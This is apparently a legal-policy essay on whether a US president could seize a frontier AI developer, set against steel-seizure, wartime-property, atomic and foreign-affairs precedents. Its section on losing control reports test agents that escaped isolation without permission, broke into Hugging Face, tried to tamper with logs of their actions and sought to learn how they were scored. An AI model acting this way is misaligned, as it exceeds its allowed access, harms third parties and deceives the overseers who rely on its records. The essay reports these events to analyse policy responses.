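A missile has few uses apart from attack, but a model that can break into a network can also help to protect one. Engineers can use a working exploit to confirm that a flaw is real and judge how serious it is. Epoch AI collected reports from companies that used Mythos Preview on their own software. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, thought it as good as elite security researchers. The security company Palo Alto Networks said that frontier models had done a year's worth of its testing in under three weeks. Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, made a similar point about repairs, saying that the developers of Linux, an operating system that runs much of the internet, had fixed more than a thousand flaws in its core in a single month (Martin 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*).

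Most people use frontier models for work unrelated to security, such as writing ordinary software, summarising documents or answering questions. Fable 5, which Anthropic sold to the public, was a version of Mythos 5 with added safeguards. A developer can put filters around a model, but it cannot split the weights into a military weapon and a consumer product. A president who claimed command of the model as a weapon would therefore also be claiming command of the product the public uses.

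Until 1996 the US government classed strong encryption software as a munition because armies use it to protect their messages. The classification, made under an arms export statute, restricted sales abroad but did not put the software companies under military command.

### Steel and weapons in Truman's order

The contrast between AI as a weapon and steel as a mere input is weaker than it first appears, because Truman wrote in his order that nearly all weapons and the atomic energy programme needed steel. He added in the order, which the Supreme Court printed after Black's opinion, that military strength depended on the economy, which also needed steel. His lawyers went further in court, arguing that the safety of American troops in Korea was directly at stake and that the president had sent those troops on his own constitutional authority.

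The government lost in 1952 even though it had tied steel closely to the fighting in Korea. Black and Jackson did not distinguish between weapons and the inputs to them when they rejected the military argument. Jackson wrote that the president has no military prerogative, without support of law, to seize property merely because it is "important or even essential" to the armed forces. A decisive weapon is by definition essential to them, so his statement still applies to frontier AI even if it is called decisive.

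The argument that frontier AI is a weapon may even help the company. Jackson relied on Congress's powers "to raise and support Armies" and "to provide and maintain a Navy", italicizing "support" and "provide". He took them to mean that Congress has the main responsibility for supplying the forces. Steel reached the armed forces only after other manufacturers had made it into other products. A model that the Pentagon wants as a weapon is itself a military supply, so it falls more directly within Congress's power than steel did.

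The difference between steel and AI matters more when the president wants to prevent harm. A foreign power that stole a model's weights could run the model itself, whereas stealing a shipload of American steel would gain it only that steel. A president who acted to stop the theft of weights would not be supplying his own forces, so Jackson's point about supply would not apply. But he would be relying on a duty to protect the country from attack, and he would need to explain why that required taking over the company.

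### What Black and Jackson wrote about military command

Truman's lawyers cited cases that had upheld broad powers for commanders during day-to-day fighting in a theatre of war. Black thought those cases irrelevant. He accepted that the idea of a theatre of war might be expanding, but did not think it covered the seizure of the mills.

Lawyers for a president who seized an AI developer would try to stretch the idea of a theatre of war again. They could say that cyber conflict has no front line, and that a data centre in Virginia may be as much a target, or a base for attack, as a ship at sea. That is a fair description of such attacks, but if the theatre of war includes any place with an internet connection, it covers the whole country all the time, and the limit that Black preserved disappears. Even on a battlefield, the power to take property is narrow. In *Mitchell v. Harmony* (1851),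 the Court held an Army officer personally liable for taking a trader's goods during the Mexican War, because no immediate danger had required it.

They could also point out that both justices were writing about a strike. Black mentioned labour disputes, and Jackson objected to the president's turning his command inward because of "a lawful economic struggle between industry and labor". An AI developer might have no dispute with its workers. How much this helps depends on the president's aim. If he seized Anthropic because it would not drop its ban on using Claude for autonomous weapons, he would be reacting to a lawful disagreement between a supplier and a customer, which is close to what Jackson had in mind. If he acted because a model had begun attacking the country's power stations, the two opinions would be much less relevant.

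Jackson's objection also applied beyond the strike. He said that the Constitution did not make the president "Commander in Chief of the country, its industries and its inhabitants". He cited the Third Amendment, which forbids the government to lodge soldiers in a private house in wartime except in a manner prescribed by law. Jackson reasoned that if a general needs an act of Congress to house troops in private homes during a war, the president's military title cannot be enough for him to take over civilian property.

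In the steel seizure case, Justice Jackson was most alarmed by the claim that Truman had gained power over industry by sending troops to Korea. A president largely controls foreign policy, so on that reasoning he could expand his authority at home by choosing to fight abroad. The weapon argument has the same fault, because the president would gain control of companies by deciding that their products were decisive weapons. A court would look for a limit that did not depend on how the president described the product, and it is hard to see what that limit would be for a technology with so many uses.

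Jackson would give the president the "widest latitude" to command the instruments of national force when they are turned "against the outside world". The president could therefore expect courts to defer if he ordered Cyber Command, the military's hacking force, to use an AI model against a foreign military. But seizing the American company that trains the model would be an act against someone inside the country.

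Clark thought that a president might act alone in a grave emergency, but he drew his main limit on that power from a case about naval warfare. In 1799, during an undeclared naval conflict with France, Congress authorised the seizure of American ships bound for French ports. The president's instructions to the Navy also covered ships coming from them, and a captain seized the *Flying Fish*, which had sailed from a French port. In *Little v. Barreme* (1804), Chief Justice John Marshall said that the president might have had this power if Congress had been silent. But because Congress had specified which ships the Navy could seize, the instructions did not protect the captain, who had to pay damages. If Congress can limit what the Navy does at sea during a conflict, it can surely limit what the president does to a company in California. Its seizure statutes, with their rules on orders, refusals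 and deadlines, would matter just as much if the president claimed to be acting as Commander in Chief.

### The nuclear comparison

The atomic bomb is the best precedent for government control of a decisive weapon. The government controlled the first bombs completely, and for years afterwards it barred private ownership of fissile material, the uranium and plutonium that can sustain an explosive chain reaction.

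Much of that control began without any statute on atomic energy. In 1942 President Franklin Roosevelt put the Army in charge of the Manhattan Project, the secret programme that built the first bombs. Companies such as DuPont and Union Carbide ran the plants under contract. The government owned the plants and the uranium because it had paid for them with money Congress had appropriated, though few members knew what they were funding. Roosevelt could control the development of this weapon without taking it from anyone because it was his own government's project.

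After the war, private companies and scientists could work on atomic energy, and the government needed a way to keep control of it. In October 1945 Truman asked Congress for legislation rather than claiming that his command of the Army gave him that control, and Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. The Act made the government the owner of all fissile material in the country and required it to compensate anyone whose material it took. It also restricted the sharing of information about the design of atomic weapons and the production of fissile material, which later led to a free-speech case over a magazine article on the hydrogen bomb.

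Congress even decided who would hold the finished bombs. It set up the civilian Atomic Energy Commission to take over from the Army, and allowed it to make bombs only if the president consented at least once a year. The president could direct the Commission to deliver weapons to the armed forces. In 1948 military leaders asked for custody of the bombs, and Truman refused. He had the final say over the most destructive weapon in the world, but exercised that authority under an act of Congress.

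A company's lawyers would argue that this history shows a president lacks the power. If commanding the armed forces had included controlling decisive weapons wherever they were, Truman would not have needed legislation to control fissile material in private hands. The president's lawyers would reply that Congress acted first, and that an act granting a power does not prove the president lacked it before. They would say Truman may have asked for a law because he wanted a lasting system with criminal penalties and a budget. They could add that in 1945 no private company had a bomb or enough material to make one, so Truman had no company to seize and no reason to test his powers.

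The president's lawyers have the stronger argument here, because the history does not settle what a president may do when Congress has been silent. But it does show that Congress can legislate on who owns the materials for a decisive weapon, who may share its design and when the military receives the weapon. A president who claimed control of frontier AI as a weapon could at most share that authority with Congress. If a court decided that Congress's existing seizure statutes covered an AI developer, the case would fall into Jackson's lowest category, and the president could win only by showing that Congress had no power over the subject. The Atomic Energy Act is strong evidence that Congress does have that power.

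Arms manufacturing supports the same conclusion. Lockheed Martin makes the Trident missiles that carry American nuclear warheads at sea, and General Dynamics builds the submarines that launch them. Private shareholders own both companies. The government controls the warheads, buys the missiles and submarines, checks the backgrounds of staff who work on secret projects and regulates exports. It does not run the companies, even though their products are as decisive as any weapon in existence.

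The president could say that he has never needed to run arms makers because they sell him what he wants. But in 1918 the War Department seized the gunmaker Smith & Wesson after the company refused to accept a federal board's ruling in a labour dispute. The department relied on a seizure power that Congress had granted in 1916, even though the company made weapons in the ordinary sense and the country had declared war and was fighting in the First World War.

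The Cairo Review predicts that AI developers will end up like arms makers, privately owned but doing classified work and giving the government priority in a crisis. It argues that this arrangement suits the American system better than public ownership, unless a sudden leap in capability changes the politics. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all worked with the Pentagon, as arms makers do, but the government did not pay for most of their research and is only one of their many customers.

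### Systems in military use and a company's own research

The command power is strongest over a model that the armed forces already use. If a company has installed a copy of its model on a classified military network, the president may order officers to use it for planning, forbid them to use it for targeting, or have them switch it off. These are ordinary decisions about equipment that no company has a right to make for him.

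The company may still have sold the model on conditions, as Anthropic did with Claude. The president can refuse to buy on those terms, as the Pentagon eventually did, or offer more money for different ones. But being commander does not entitle him to the product on terms the seller never agreed to, any more than it lets him take a lorry from a dealer who will not lower the price. In response to the dispute, Rozenshtein argued in a piece reprinted by The Volokh Conspiracy (2026) that Congress should set the rules for military AI, rather than the Pentagon or the company.

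The president's position is weaker when the model runs on the company's servers and soldiers reach it over a network, because the company can change the model or cut off access without touching any government property. The Cairo Review names military dependence as one development that could push Washington towards a takeover, because a government that relies on a model for targeting or strategic warning will demand guaranteed access and the right to override the developer. That need is serious, but the president's orders bind soldiers, and the engineers who keep the service running are civilians. He could obtain guaranteed access in advance by paying for it or by asking Congress to require it.

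The president's claim is weakest over a company's research. The armed forces do not have a model that is still being trained, and they may never buy it. The president could argue only that it is likely to become a decisive weapon. If that were enough, his command would extend to university laboratories, small start-ups and any engineer whose work might one day be useful in war. Congress also spends much of its work on the defence budget deciding which weapons the country should develop. In 1975 it voted to close Safeguard, an anti-missile system in North Dakota, within two months of its becoming fully operational. It would be strange if Congress could end the development of the Army's own weapons but had no say when a president took over a private company's research.

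If Congress provides the money, a president who wants a frontier model under military command can order the Pentagon to train one, as Roosevelt ordered the Army to build the atomic bomb. That would be slow, and the best researchers might not join. The president could then argue that the country cannot wait because a rival may build one first, but he would be relying more on urgency than on his command of the armed forces.

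## Decisive strategic advantage as an emergency that cannot wait for Congress

The claim that the United States cannot wait for Congress rests on the belief that the first country to build sufficiently advanced AI could dominate all the others, and that the losers would never catch up. Writers on AI call such a lead a decisive strategic advantage. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the term its usual meaning in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), as a technological and general superiority great enough to allow "complete world domination". He also wrote that governments would probably try to nationalise a project on their territory if they thought it was close to such a breakthrough.

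A president who feared that a rival would gain a decisive strategic advantage could argue that waiting too long would be a permanent mistake, because a country under a rival's control would have no later election, statute or court ruling to correct it. Truman never made a similar argument. He warned that a steel strike would endanger troops in Korea, but the mills could have resumed production when the strike ended.

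### How a small lead could become decisive

Bostrom thought the outcome depended mainly on how long AI takes to go from roughly human ability to far beyond it. If that takes decades, several projects will make the transition side by side, but if it takes days, the first will finish before the second has begun. At speeds in between, a modest lead may be enough. In his example, the transition takes a year and the leader starts six months ahead. For the first nine months, most of the improvement comes from people. The system then reaches a crossover, after which it contributes more to its own improvement than everyone else does, and the last stage takes three months. The leader finishes three months before its rival reaches the crossover, and could use that time to disable the rival's project.

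Bostrom chose those numbers as an illustration. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) gives a current account of the same mechanism. The AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio co-wrote it, along with staff of OpenAI and Anthropic. The paper describes a loop in which AI systems do AI research, the research produces better systems, and those systems form a larger and faster research workforce. Better software can go back into the research almost at once, whereas new chips and data centres take years to build.

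Whether the loop speeds up or dies out depends on what researchers call r, the returns to research effort. Roughly, r is the number of times the efficiency of AI software doubles when total research effort doubles. More efficient software lets the same chips run more AI researchers. If r is above 1, each doubling of efficiency adds enough labour to make the next one come sooner. If r is exactly 1, progress continues at a steady rate. If r is below 1, the difficulty of finding new ideas grows faster than the workforce, and progress fades.

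Chan and colleagues report central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. If AI did all the research, r stayed in that range and nothing else slowed the work, the pace of progress would rise tenfold in about a year and a half. A year's progress at today's rate would then take about five weeks. A developer working at that pace would gain nine months of progress every month on a rival still working at today's pace.

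Several obstacles could slow or prevent such an explosion. Researchers must test ideas on expensive chips, and if experiments have to grow in step with the largest training runs, the limited data suggest that software alone could not produce an explosion. Training runs can take three months or more. Some tasks may resist automation, and nobody has good data on which ones. Chan and colleagues call the evidence preliminary and sometimes mixed. They say the productivity gains from automation have not yet reached the threshold for an explosion, though newer systems are probably approaching it.

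### The American lead and the forecasts of 2026

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the security case bluntly in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a 2024 essay in his series *Situational Awareness*. He argued that superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, would bring a decisive economic and military advantage, that China was still in the race, and that the survival of the free world would be at stake.

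Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, take superintelligence just as seriously but expect rivals to respond to a state's aggressive bid for sole dominance with preventive sabotage, from covert cyberattacks to strikes on data centres. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with nuclear deterrence, and think it already describes relations between the AI powers. If they are right, no country can easily gain a decisive lead, which weakens the case for an emergency seizure.

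Evidence on the size of the American lead is thin. jhallard put it at about seven months over Chinese developers in early 2026, without giving a source. Chan and colleagues cite a May 2026 analysis by Edwards and Emberson, *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*. It compares types of model, not countries, but it is a rough check on the first figure because many of the best open models are Chinese. Both gaps are far shorter than the four years between the first American and Soviet atomic tests, and that lead did not give the United States lasting control of its rival. But a short lead could matter more in AI, because AI may help to design better AI, whereas atomic bombs could not help to design better bombs.

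The share of AI research done by AI has grown quickly. Anthropic reported that AI wrote over 80 per cent of its approved code in May 2026, up from low single digits in January 2025. It also estimated, using ratings from its own models, that the share of research and development work AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 per cent in March to 26 per cent in August. Both figures are the company's measurements of itself. Chan and colleagues also note that OpenAI's GPT-6 still fails some research debugging tasks that experienced people can finish in hours or days.

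Forecasts differ on how quickly AI progress will accelerate. Chan and colleagues expect AI to automate most AI research, and possibly all of it, within a few years. They cite tentative extrapolations in which AI completes months-long research projects by mid-2028. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, contrasts this expectation of rapid takeoff with a "persistent bottleneck" position, in which basic constraints limit progress regardless of how much research AI does. It also describes a more gradual path, in which AI speeds up research slightly, then modestly, before doing so dramatically, and weaker systems change the world enough beforehand to give warning.

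There is also disagreement about whether a small lead in AI would be decisive. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes one doctrine that holds that whoever automates AI research first, even by a small margin, can turn that margin into an insurmountable one. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) gives reasons to doubt this. Very advanced AI might defeat an opponent that has only today's models but fail against one that is slightly behind. Military strength may depend mostly on having large numbers of weapons such as drones, and a rival with nuclear missiles can deter a more intelligent enemy. On this view, a lead is decisive only if it is large enough to undermine nuclear deterrence, which may be hard to achieve.

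A president's lawyers could therefore show that serious experts regard a decisive advantage as possible and that the trend they worry about is real, but not that such an advantage is about to happen.

### The power that Burton and Clark left open

Of the Supreme Court's 1952 opinions, Burton's and Clark's leave the most room for an emergency argument. Burton distinguished the steel dispute from "an imminent invasion or threatened attack" and wrote that the Court did not face the question of what a president could do in such a catastrophe. He did not say that a president would have the power to act.

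Clark went further, arguing that the Constitution gives the president "extensive authority in times of grave and imperative national emergency". He quoted Lincoln, who had asked whether it was possible to lose the nation and yet preserve the Constitution. Clark wrote that when Congress has provided no procedure for a crisis, the president's independent power depends on how grave the situation is. The three dissenters would have upheld even Truman's seizure, so four of the nine justices accepted some emergency power of this kind. But no majority adopted Clark's rule, and a dissent does not bind later courts.

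The two opinions would apply differently to an AI race. Clark considered how grave the danger was, and few dangers could be worse than permanent domination by a hostile state. Burton considered whether an attack was close, and a forecast that a rival will gain a decisive lead predicts only conditions in which an attack might succeed. Even while American soldiers were dying in Korea, Burton did not think that a shutdown of the industry supplying them was comparable to an invasion.

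Even under Clark's rule, the gravity of an emergency matters only if Congress has not set procedures for that kind of crisis. A president could more easily claim that Congress had not done so if he seized the developer to prevent a catastrophe than to get a model for the military.

### Taking property before the enemy arrives

Older cases show how close a danger must be before officials may take private property without a statute. In *Mitchell v. Harmony* (1851), a merchant was following the American army into Mexico to trade, with official permission. When he decided to turn back, officers forced him to continue to Chihuahua, about 300 miles away, and used his wagons and mules in battle. He lost his goods when the army left the city, and a jury awarded him about $90,000.

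Chief Justice Roger Taney, writing for the Supreme Court, accepted that an officer may take private property to keep it from the enemy or to use it for the public. But the danger must be "immediate and impending", or the need so urgent that civil authorities would act too late. The officer must prove what the emergency was, and good motives are not enough. A court judges him on what he had reasonable grounds to believe at the time, even if his information later proves false.

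That last point would help a president, because he would not have to prove that a forecast was correct. Taney also wrote that being far from home gave an officer no more power over a citizen's property than he would have at home in similar circumstances, which implies that he has some power at home too. But the president would have to reasonably believe that the peril was immediate, and the experts who take an intelligence explosion most seriously wrote in September 2026 that its conditions did not yet exist.

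The purpose of the seizure would also be a problem. The officers in Mexico took the wagons to help a distant expedition succeed, and Taney held that the law does not allow taking property for that reason, however patriotic the enterprise. A president who seized an AI developer to make sure the United States won a race would have much the same purpose.

*United States v. Russell* (1871), a case about steamboats that the Union army used in the Civil War, also requires that the emergency allow neither delay nor "a resort to any other source of supply", according to FindLaw's text. Several American companies work at the frontier, and jhallard wrote in early 2026 that they changed places at the top within weeks or even days. A president who wanted the best available model could usually buy something close to it from another company.

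*United States v. Caltex (Philippines), Inc.* (1952), which the Supreme Court decided six months after *Youngstown*, concerned oil terminals in Manila that Army engineers blew up on 31 December 1941 as Japanese troops entered the city. The oil companies that owned the terminals accepted that the Army had the right to destroy them and sued only for payment. The government had already paid for the fuel and vehicles that the Army used or destroyed. The Court held that the government owed nothing for the terminals, because the Army had destroyed them to keep them from the invader and had not taken them for its own use.

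Black and Douglas dissented in *Caltex* because they thought the government should pay, but Douglas wrote for both that he had "no doubt that the military had authority" to choose this property for destruction. These two justices had left the president the least room in the steel case, so their dissent suggests that even they accepted some power to destroy property in the path of an advancing army. Neither opinion in *Caltex* cited a statute for that power.

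The decision would help a president whose officials caught foreign intruders copying model weights. An order to disconnect the servers, or as a last resort to wipe them, would resemble the demolition in Manila if no copy had already got out. The decision would be much less useful in a race with China, because destroying an American model does nothing to slow a Chinese one, and a president who wants to win needs the model intact and under his control. Seizing it would be a taking for use, which must meet the stricter conditions in *Mitchell* and *Russell*.

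### What happened when the steelworkers went on strike

Truman's officials had also forecast a catastrophe, and events tested their forecast. Defense Secretary Robert Lovett swore that a stoppage would "result immediately in serious curtailment" of weapons production. He said that 84 per cent of the output of certain alloy steels went into military products and 35 per cent of another form of steel went into ammunition, most of it for Korea. Other officials swore that the country had no appreciable stocks of steel. Vinson pointed out in his dissent that the companies had not contradicted any of this.

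The steelworkers walked out on the day of the ruling and stayed out for 53 days. Steelmakers lost many millions of tons of production, and factories that depended on steel laid off workers. In late July the Army shut a large shell plant because it had run out of steel, and Lovett complained that no enemy could have crippled production so effectively. But the front in Korea held, and the shell plant closed about seven weeks after the strike began, so the strike did harm defence production as Lovett had warned, but not "immediately".

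The test is imperfect, because the seizure kept the mills running through April and May and gave customers two more months of steel. But officials in 1952 knew how much steel each weapon needed and the hour the strike would start, whereas nobody can say when a decisive lead in AI would arise or how many months of delay would lose it.

Congress also responded faster than the emergency unfolded. On 10 June Truman asked it for authority to seize the mills, and the Senate voted the same day to ask him to use the Taft-Hartley Act instead. He declined. The union and the companies settled on 24 July.

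### Whether Congress would have time

Jackson doubted that emergencies require a president to act without Congress. He thought Congress could grant large emergency powers with "ease, expedition and safety". Congress declared war on Japan the day after the attack on Pearl Harbor, and authorised force three days after the attacks of 11 September 2001. A lead of four to seven months gives Congress far more time than that.

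The president could reply by citing Chan and colleagues, who expect progress during an intelligence explosion to outrun normal policymaking. The lead might last for months but be possible to save for only weeks, and that time might run out before the evidence convinced Congress. Yet Chan and colleagues recommend that policymakers prepare plans in advance and activate them as evidence emerges. Jackson described the same technique in 1952. Congress had passed emergency powers that lay dormant until a president invoked them, and the Attorney General had counted 99 of them in 1939.

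Congress could do this for AI now. The Cairo Review reports that a draft bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee already refers to "potential nationalization or other strategic measures" for superintelligence. The draft has no legal force, but it makes it harder to claim that nobody in Congress could have foreseen the problem.

The speed argument is also weaker if the president saw the breakthrough coming. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, wrote in the discussion under KatjaGrace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014) that a decisive advantage depends on change that is both very fast and largely unexpected. He thought better communication and decision-making would make it less likely. A president with good evidence of a coming breakthrough could show it to congressional leaders, in secret if necessary, so the better his evidence, the harder it would be to explain why he had not asked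 Congress. He could justify not asking only if the evidence had arrived within the last few days.

If Congress knew of the danger and did nothing, the president could quote Jackson's admission that "only Congress itself can prevent power from slipping through its fingers". But Jackson was warning legislators about politics, and he voted against Truman even though Congress had not acted on Truman's two messages about the seizure.

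### Emergencies that a president can create

Jackson also suspected that the framers had left out a general emergency power on purpose, because such powers "would tend to kindle emergencies". He named only one exception, the suspension of habeas corpus (the right to challenge one's detention in court) during rebellion or invasion. His example was Germany between the wars, where the president could suspend civil rights without parliament's agreement. Governments used that power more than 250 times in 13 years, and Hitler then used it to end those rights permanently.

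An AI race could produce the same effect between countries. If an American president seized the leading developer to win the race, China's leaders might reasonably see it as the bid for dominance that Hendrycks and colleagues expect rivals to answer with sabotage. The president would then face the kind of threatened attack Burton had in mind, partly because of his own seizure. The Cairo Review predicts a milder version, in which Beijing treats every link between American companies and their government as evidence of a plan to contain China. The race exists whatever the president does, but taking over a company with the declared aim of superiority would give rivals new evidence of his intentions.

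The president's stronger answer would be that nobody could repair the mistake if he waited and the forecast proved right. He might claim that even a small probability therefore justifies acting now. But a seizure may be hard to reverse as well. The government could not reliably recall every copy of the weights, and researchers who left might not return. Jhallard argues that small differences between AI developers compound, partly because a better coding model helps its makers build the next one. If so, even a small disruption could do serious damage, and a takeover that set the leader back half a year could erase nearly all of a seven-month lead.

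A mistaken seizure could do lasting damage to the constitutional system too. Chan and colleagues worry that an intelligence explosion would erode the checks between branches of government, and that officials could use powers over AI research to slow every company except a favoured one. A president who took control alone would hold the most capable systems in the country before any other branch had agreed to limits on their use. The permanence argument is therefore at least as good a reason to involve Congress as to bypass it. It helps the president most when his order is easy to undo, such as one tightening security at a data centre for two weeks while Congress meets.

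### Losing control of AI systems

A developer might also lose control of its own AI, even without a rival or a race. This has already happened on a small scale. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of about 1,200 AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, which it had meant to keep isolated from one another. According to Chan and colleagues, the agents coordinated through a makeshift message board, gained internet access without permission and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to obtain private information. They also tried to tamper with records of their actions. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found in August that about 700 of the agents had joined the attack and that their main motive seemed to be learning how the test was scored.

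An event like this fits emergency doctrine better than a race does. The attack is under way, so officials can prove it from logs and damaged systems instead of relying on a forecast. Stopping it resembles pulling down houses in the path of a fire, which the Court in *Caltex* treated as a long-accepted power of government. The reason for intervening also disappears once the agents are off and the systems are secure, whereas a president could cite a race for as long as any rival kept working.

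The July intrusion itself would not have justified a seizure. OpenAI also wanted its agents stopped, so nobody needed to take over the company to stop them. Ordinary legal remedies were also available, and California sued OpenAI in November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. Courts can act quickly enough in many such emergencies. In April 2021, for example, the Justice Department announced that a federal court had allowed the FBI to remove hackers' tools from hundreds of privately owned computers without asking the owners first. To justify a seizure, a president would have to show, in Taney's terms, that civil authority would be too late.

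In a worse case, the president might be able to show an emergency that cannot wait for Congress. Chan and colleagues describe more capable systems that keep running outside their developer's computers and form networks that are difficult to contain. If such agents were disabling hospitals or power stations, and the company could not stop them or refused to try, Clark's test of gravity would favour the president. Burton referred to a threatened attack without requiring a foreign attacker, and no statute clearly deals with the problem. A court would probably be reluctant to order the systems turned back on.

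Even then, the emergency would justify cutting power or network connections at particular data centres, and perhaps taking temporary control of the machines involved. It would not obviously justify running the company, whose engineers would be among the few people able to work out what had gone wrong. Taking over the developer would also not stop agents that had already copied themselves to computers elsewhere, and officials would need separate authority to reach those computers.

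A president could not easily justify a seizure by citing both the race with China and the danger of losing control of AI. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) treats loss of control as one of the risks that an arms race creates, alongside war and domination by whoever wins. Seizing a developer to speed up its work would increase the risk of losing control of its systems, while seizing it because its systems were out of control would require slowing it down, which would shrink any lead over China.

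## Foreign-affairs power and keeping model weights from adversaries

Unlike the steel mills Truman seized in 1952, model weights can leave the country in minutes. An employee can send the files, a company can store them in a data centre abroad, and an intruder can steal a copy. A president who seized a developer to prevent this could argue that he was acting in foreign affairs, where courts have given presidents more freedom than they gave Truman over domestic industry. He would only have to show that a foreign adversary wants the weights and might get them. That is plausible, and it does not require him to show that a commercial product is a weapon or predict when a rival might gain a decisive lead.

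The foreign-affairs power is probably the government's best legal basis for seizing a developer to keep model weights from adversaries. But it gets weaker as the president moves from blocking a transfer abroad to controlling files that stay in the country, and a seizure would take place in the country.

### What the foreign-affairs cases allow

Presidents' lawyers usually cite the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *United States v. Curtiss-Wright Export Corp.* (1936) for the foreign-affairs power. The case arose from a war between Bolivia and Paraguay over the Chaco region. On 28 May 1934 Congress passed a resolution that made it a crime to sell arms in the United States to either side once the president found that a ban might help restore peace and proclaimed one. President Franklin Roosevelt did so the same day. Prosecutors later charged Curtiss-Wright with conspiring to sell fifteen machine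 guns to Bolivia. The company argued that Congress had handed its lawmaking power to the president by letting him decide whether the ban began, when it ended and what exceptions it had.

Justice George Sutherland, writing for the Court, rejected that argument. He reasoned that the states had given up part of their power over internal affairs in the Constitution, but had never held power over foreign relations, which passed from the British Crown to the United States as a whole. He called the president the nation's "sole organ" in foreign relations because the president alone negotiates for it, and added that the president has confidential sources that Congress lacks. Sutherland concluded that Congress may give the president looser instructions about foreign affairs than about domestic ones. He also wrote that the president's own power over international relations "does not require as a basis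 for its exercise an act of Congress".

Lawyers defending a seizure would quote that remark, but the result in *Curtiss-Wright* did not depend on it. Roosevelt had acted under a resolution of Congress, and the Court had to decide only whether Congress could give him so much discretion. Sutherland described the president's authority as a grant from Congress "plus" his own power. In a footnote to his 1952 opinion, Jackson wrote that *Curtiss-Wright* suggested a president might act in external affairs without Congress, but not that he might act against a statute. He also called much of the opinion dictum, meaning remarks that were unnecessary to the decision and do not bind later courts.

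Sutherland's history also helps the company. To show that broad grants of discretion were normal, he cited trade restrictions from 1794 onwards in which Congress had let presidents impose and lift embargoes on shipping, suspend or resume trade with France, and stop exports of coal and war material. In each of his examples, Congress had legislated first. Frankfurter gave weight to long practice, and presidents have long restricted exports under statutes. When the main export-control statute lapsed in the 1990s and again in 2001, presidents kept its rules in force by declaring emergencies under IEEPA, rather than claiming the power as their own. Congress passed a permanent replacement, the Export Control Reform Act, in 2018. The Constitution also gives Congress the power to regulate commerce with foreign nations.

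Presidents have some foreign-affairs power that Congress cannot override. In *Zivotofsky v. Kerry* (2015), the Supreme Court sided with a president who had refused to follow a statute on how passports should describe a birth in Jerusalem, because only the president can recognise foreign governments and their territory. But the Court refused to read *Curtiss-Wright* as freeing the president from Congress's lawmaking power in foreign relations generally. Keeping technology in the country is very different from recognising a foreign state, and Congress has legislated on exports since the eighteenth century.

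In *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981), the U.S. Supreme Court let a president interfere with Americans' legal rights at home to settle a foreign crisis. President Jimmy Carter had frozen Iranian assets after Iran took American diplomats hostage in November 1979. Dames & Moore sued for about $3.4 million it said Iran owed it for work on a planned nuclear power station, and obtained court orders that held Iranian bank property as security. To free the hostages in January 1981, the United States agreed to cancel such orders, transfer the assets and send the lawsuits to an international tribunal. Carter and then Ronald Reagan carried out the agreement by executive order.

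Justice William Rehnquist, writing for the Court, found that IEEPA authorised the president to cancel the orders and transfer the assets, since Iran had an interest in the property. No statute authorised him to suspend the lawsuits, but the Court upheld the suspension for several reasons taken together. Congress had passed related laws that gave presidents wide discretion. Presidents had long settled Americans' claims against foreign governments by agreement, at least ten times since 1952, and Congress had accepted this. The tribunal gave the companies another place to pursue their money, and the settlement was a necessary part of ending a major dispute with another country. Rehnquist stressed that the Court was not giving the president unlimited power to settle claims, and he left open whether the government owed the companies compensation for a taking.

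The decision would be most useful to a president who had made an agreement with a foreign government. If the United States and China agreed to limit training runs, for example, and the president ordered American developers to comply, his lawyers could compare the order with the Iranian settlement, but they could not point to a history of similar orders that Congress had accepted. A president who seized weights to keep them from China would lack both that history and an agreement to carry out, and the property would belong to an American company, not a foreign state.

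A president may sometimes control conduct at home for foreign reasons. The arms resolution in *Curtiss-Wright* banned sales inside the United States because of their effect on a foreign war. But Congress had made those sales a crime. If a foreign purpose were enough without a statute, Truman would have won the steel case, because he wanted the steel for the war in Korea.

### The letter to Anthropic

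In June 2026 the government used a statute to extend its power over exports into the operations of an American AI company. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which licenses exports of civilian technology with military uses, can send a company an is-informed letter, which requires it to get an export licence for a named item without BIS publishing a rule. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that the department had regularly sent such letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, often as a step towards a wider public rule.

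Anthropic received a letter signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, days after releasing Fable 5. Bloomberg obtained a copy, and its report appears in News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Until further notice, Anthropic had to apply for a licence before sending either model to another country or transferring it to any foreigner, "wherever located". Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary.

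The words "wherever located" extended the order to foreign persons inside the United States. A foreign person is, broadly, anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident. Export law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreign person in the United States as an export to that person's home country, which lawyers call a deemed export. The letter therefore covered a Canadian student using Fable 5 in Boston and Anthropic engineers who were in the country on work visas.

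Lutnick had restricted only foreigners, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for all its customers that evening, including Americans. It reportedly had as little as ninety minutes to comply, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*. Its older models stayed available.

The government and the company gave conflicting reasons for the order. Sacks said that a trusted partner of both had demonstrated the way round Fable's safeguards, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Rozenshtein reports that the partner was apparently Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and hosts its models. An anonymous White House official told Politico that the export controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us". In July, a member of a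 House committee asked Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, whether Amazon's chief executive had raised the alarm with the White House. Kessler said that the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call" (S&P Global, 2026).

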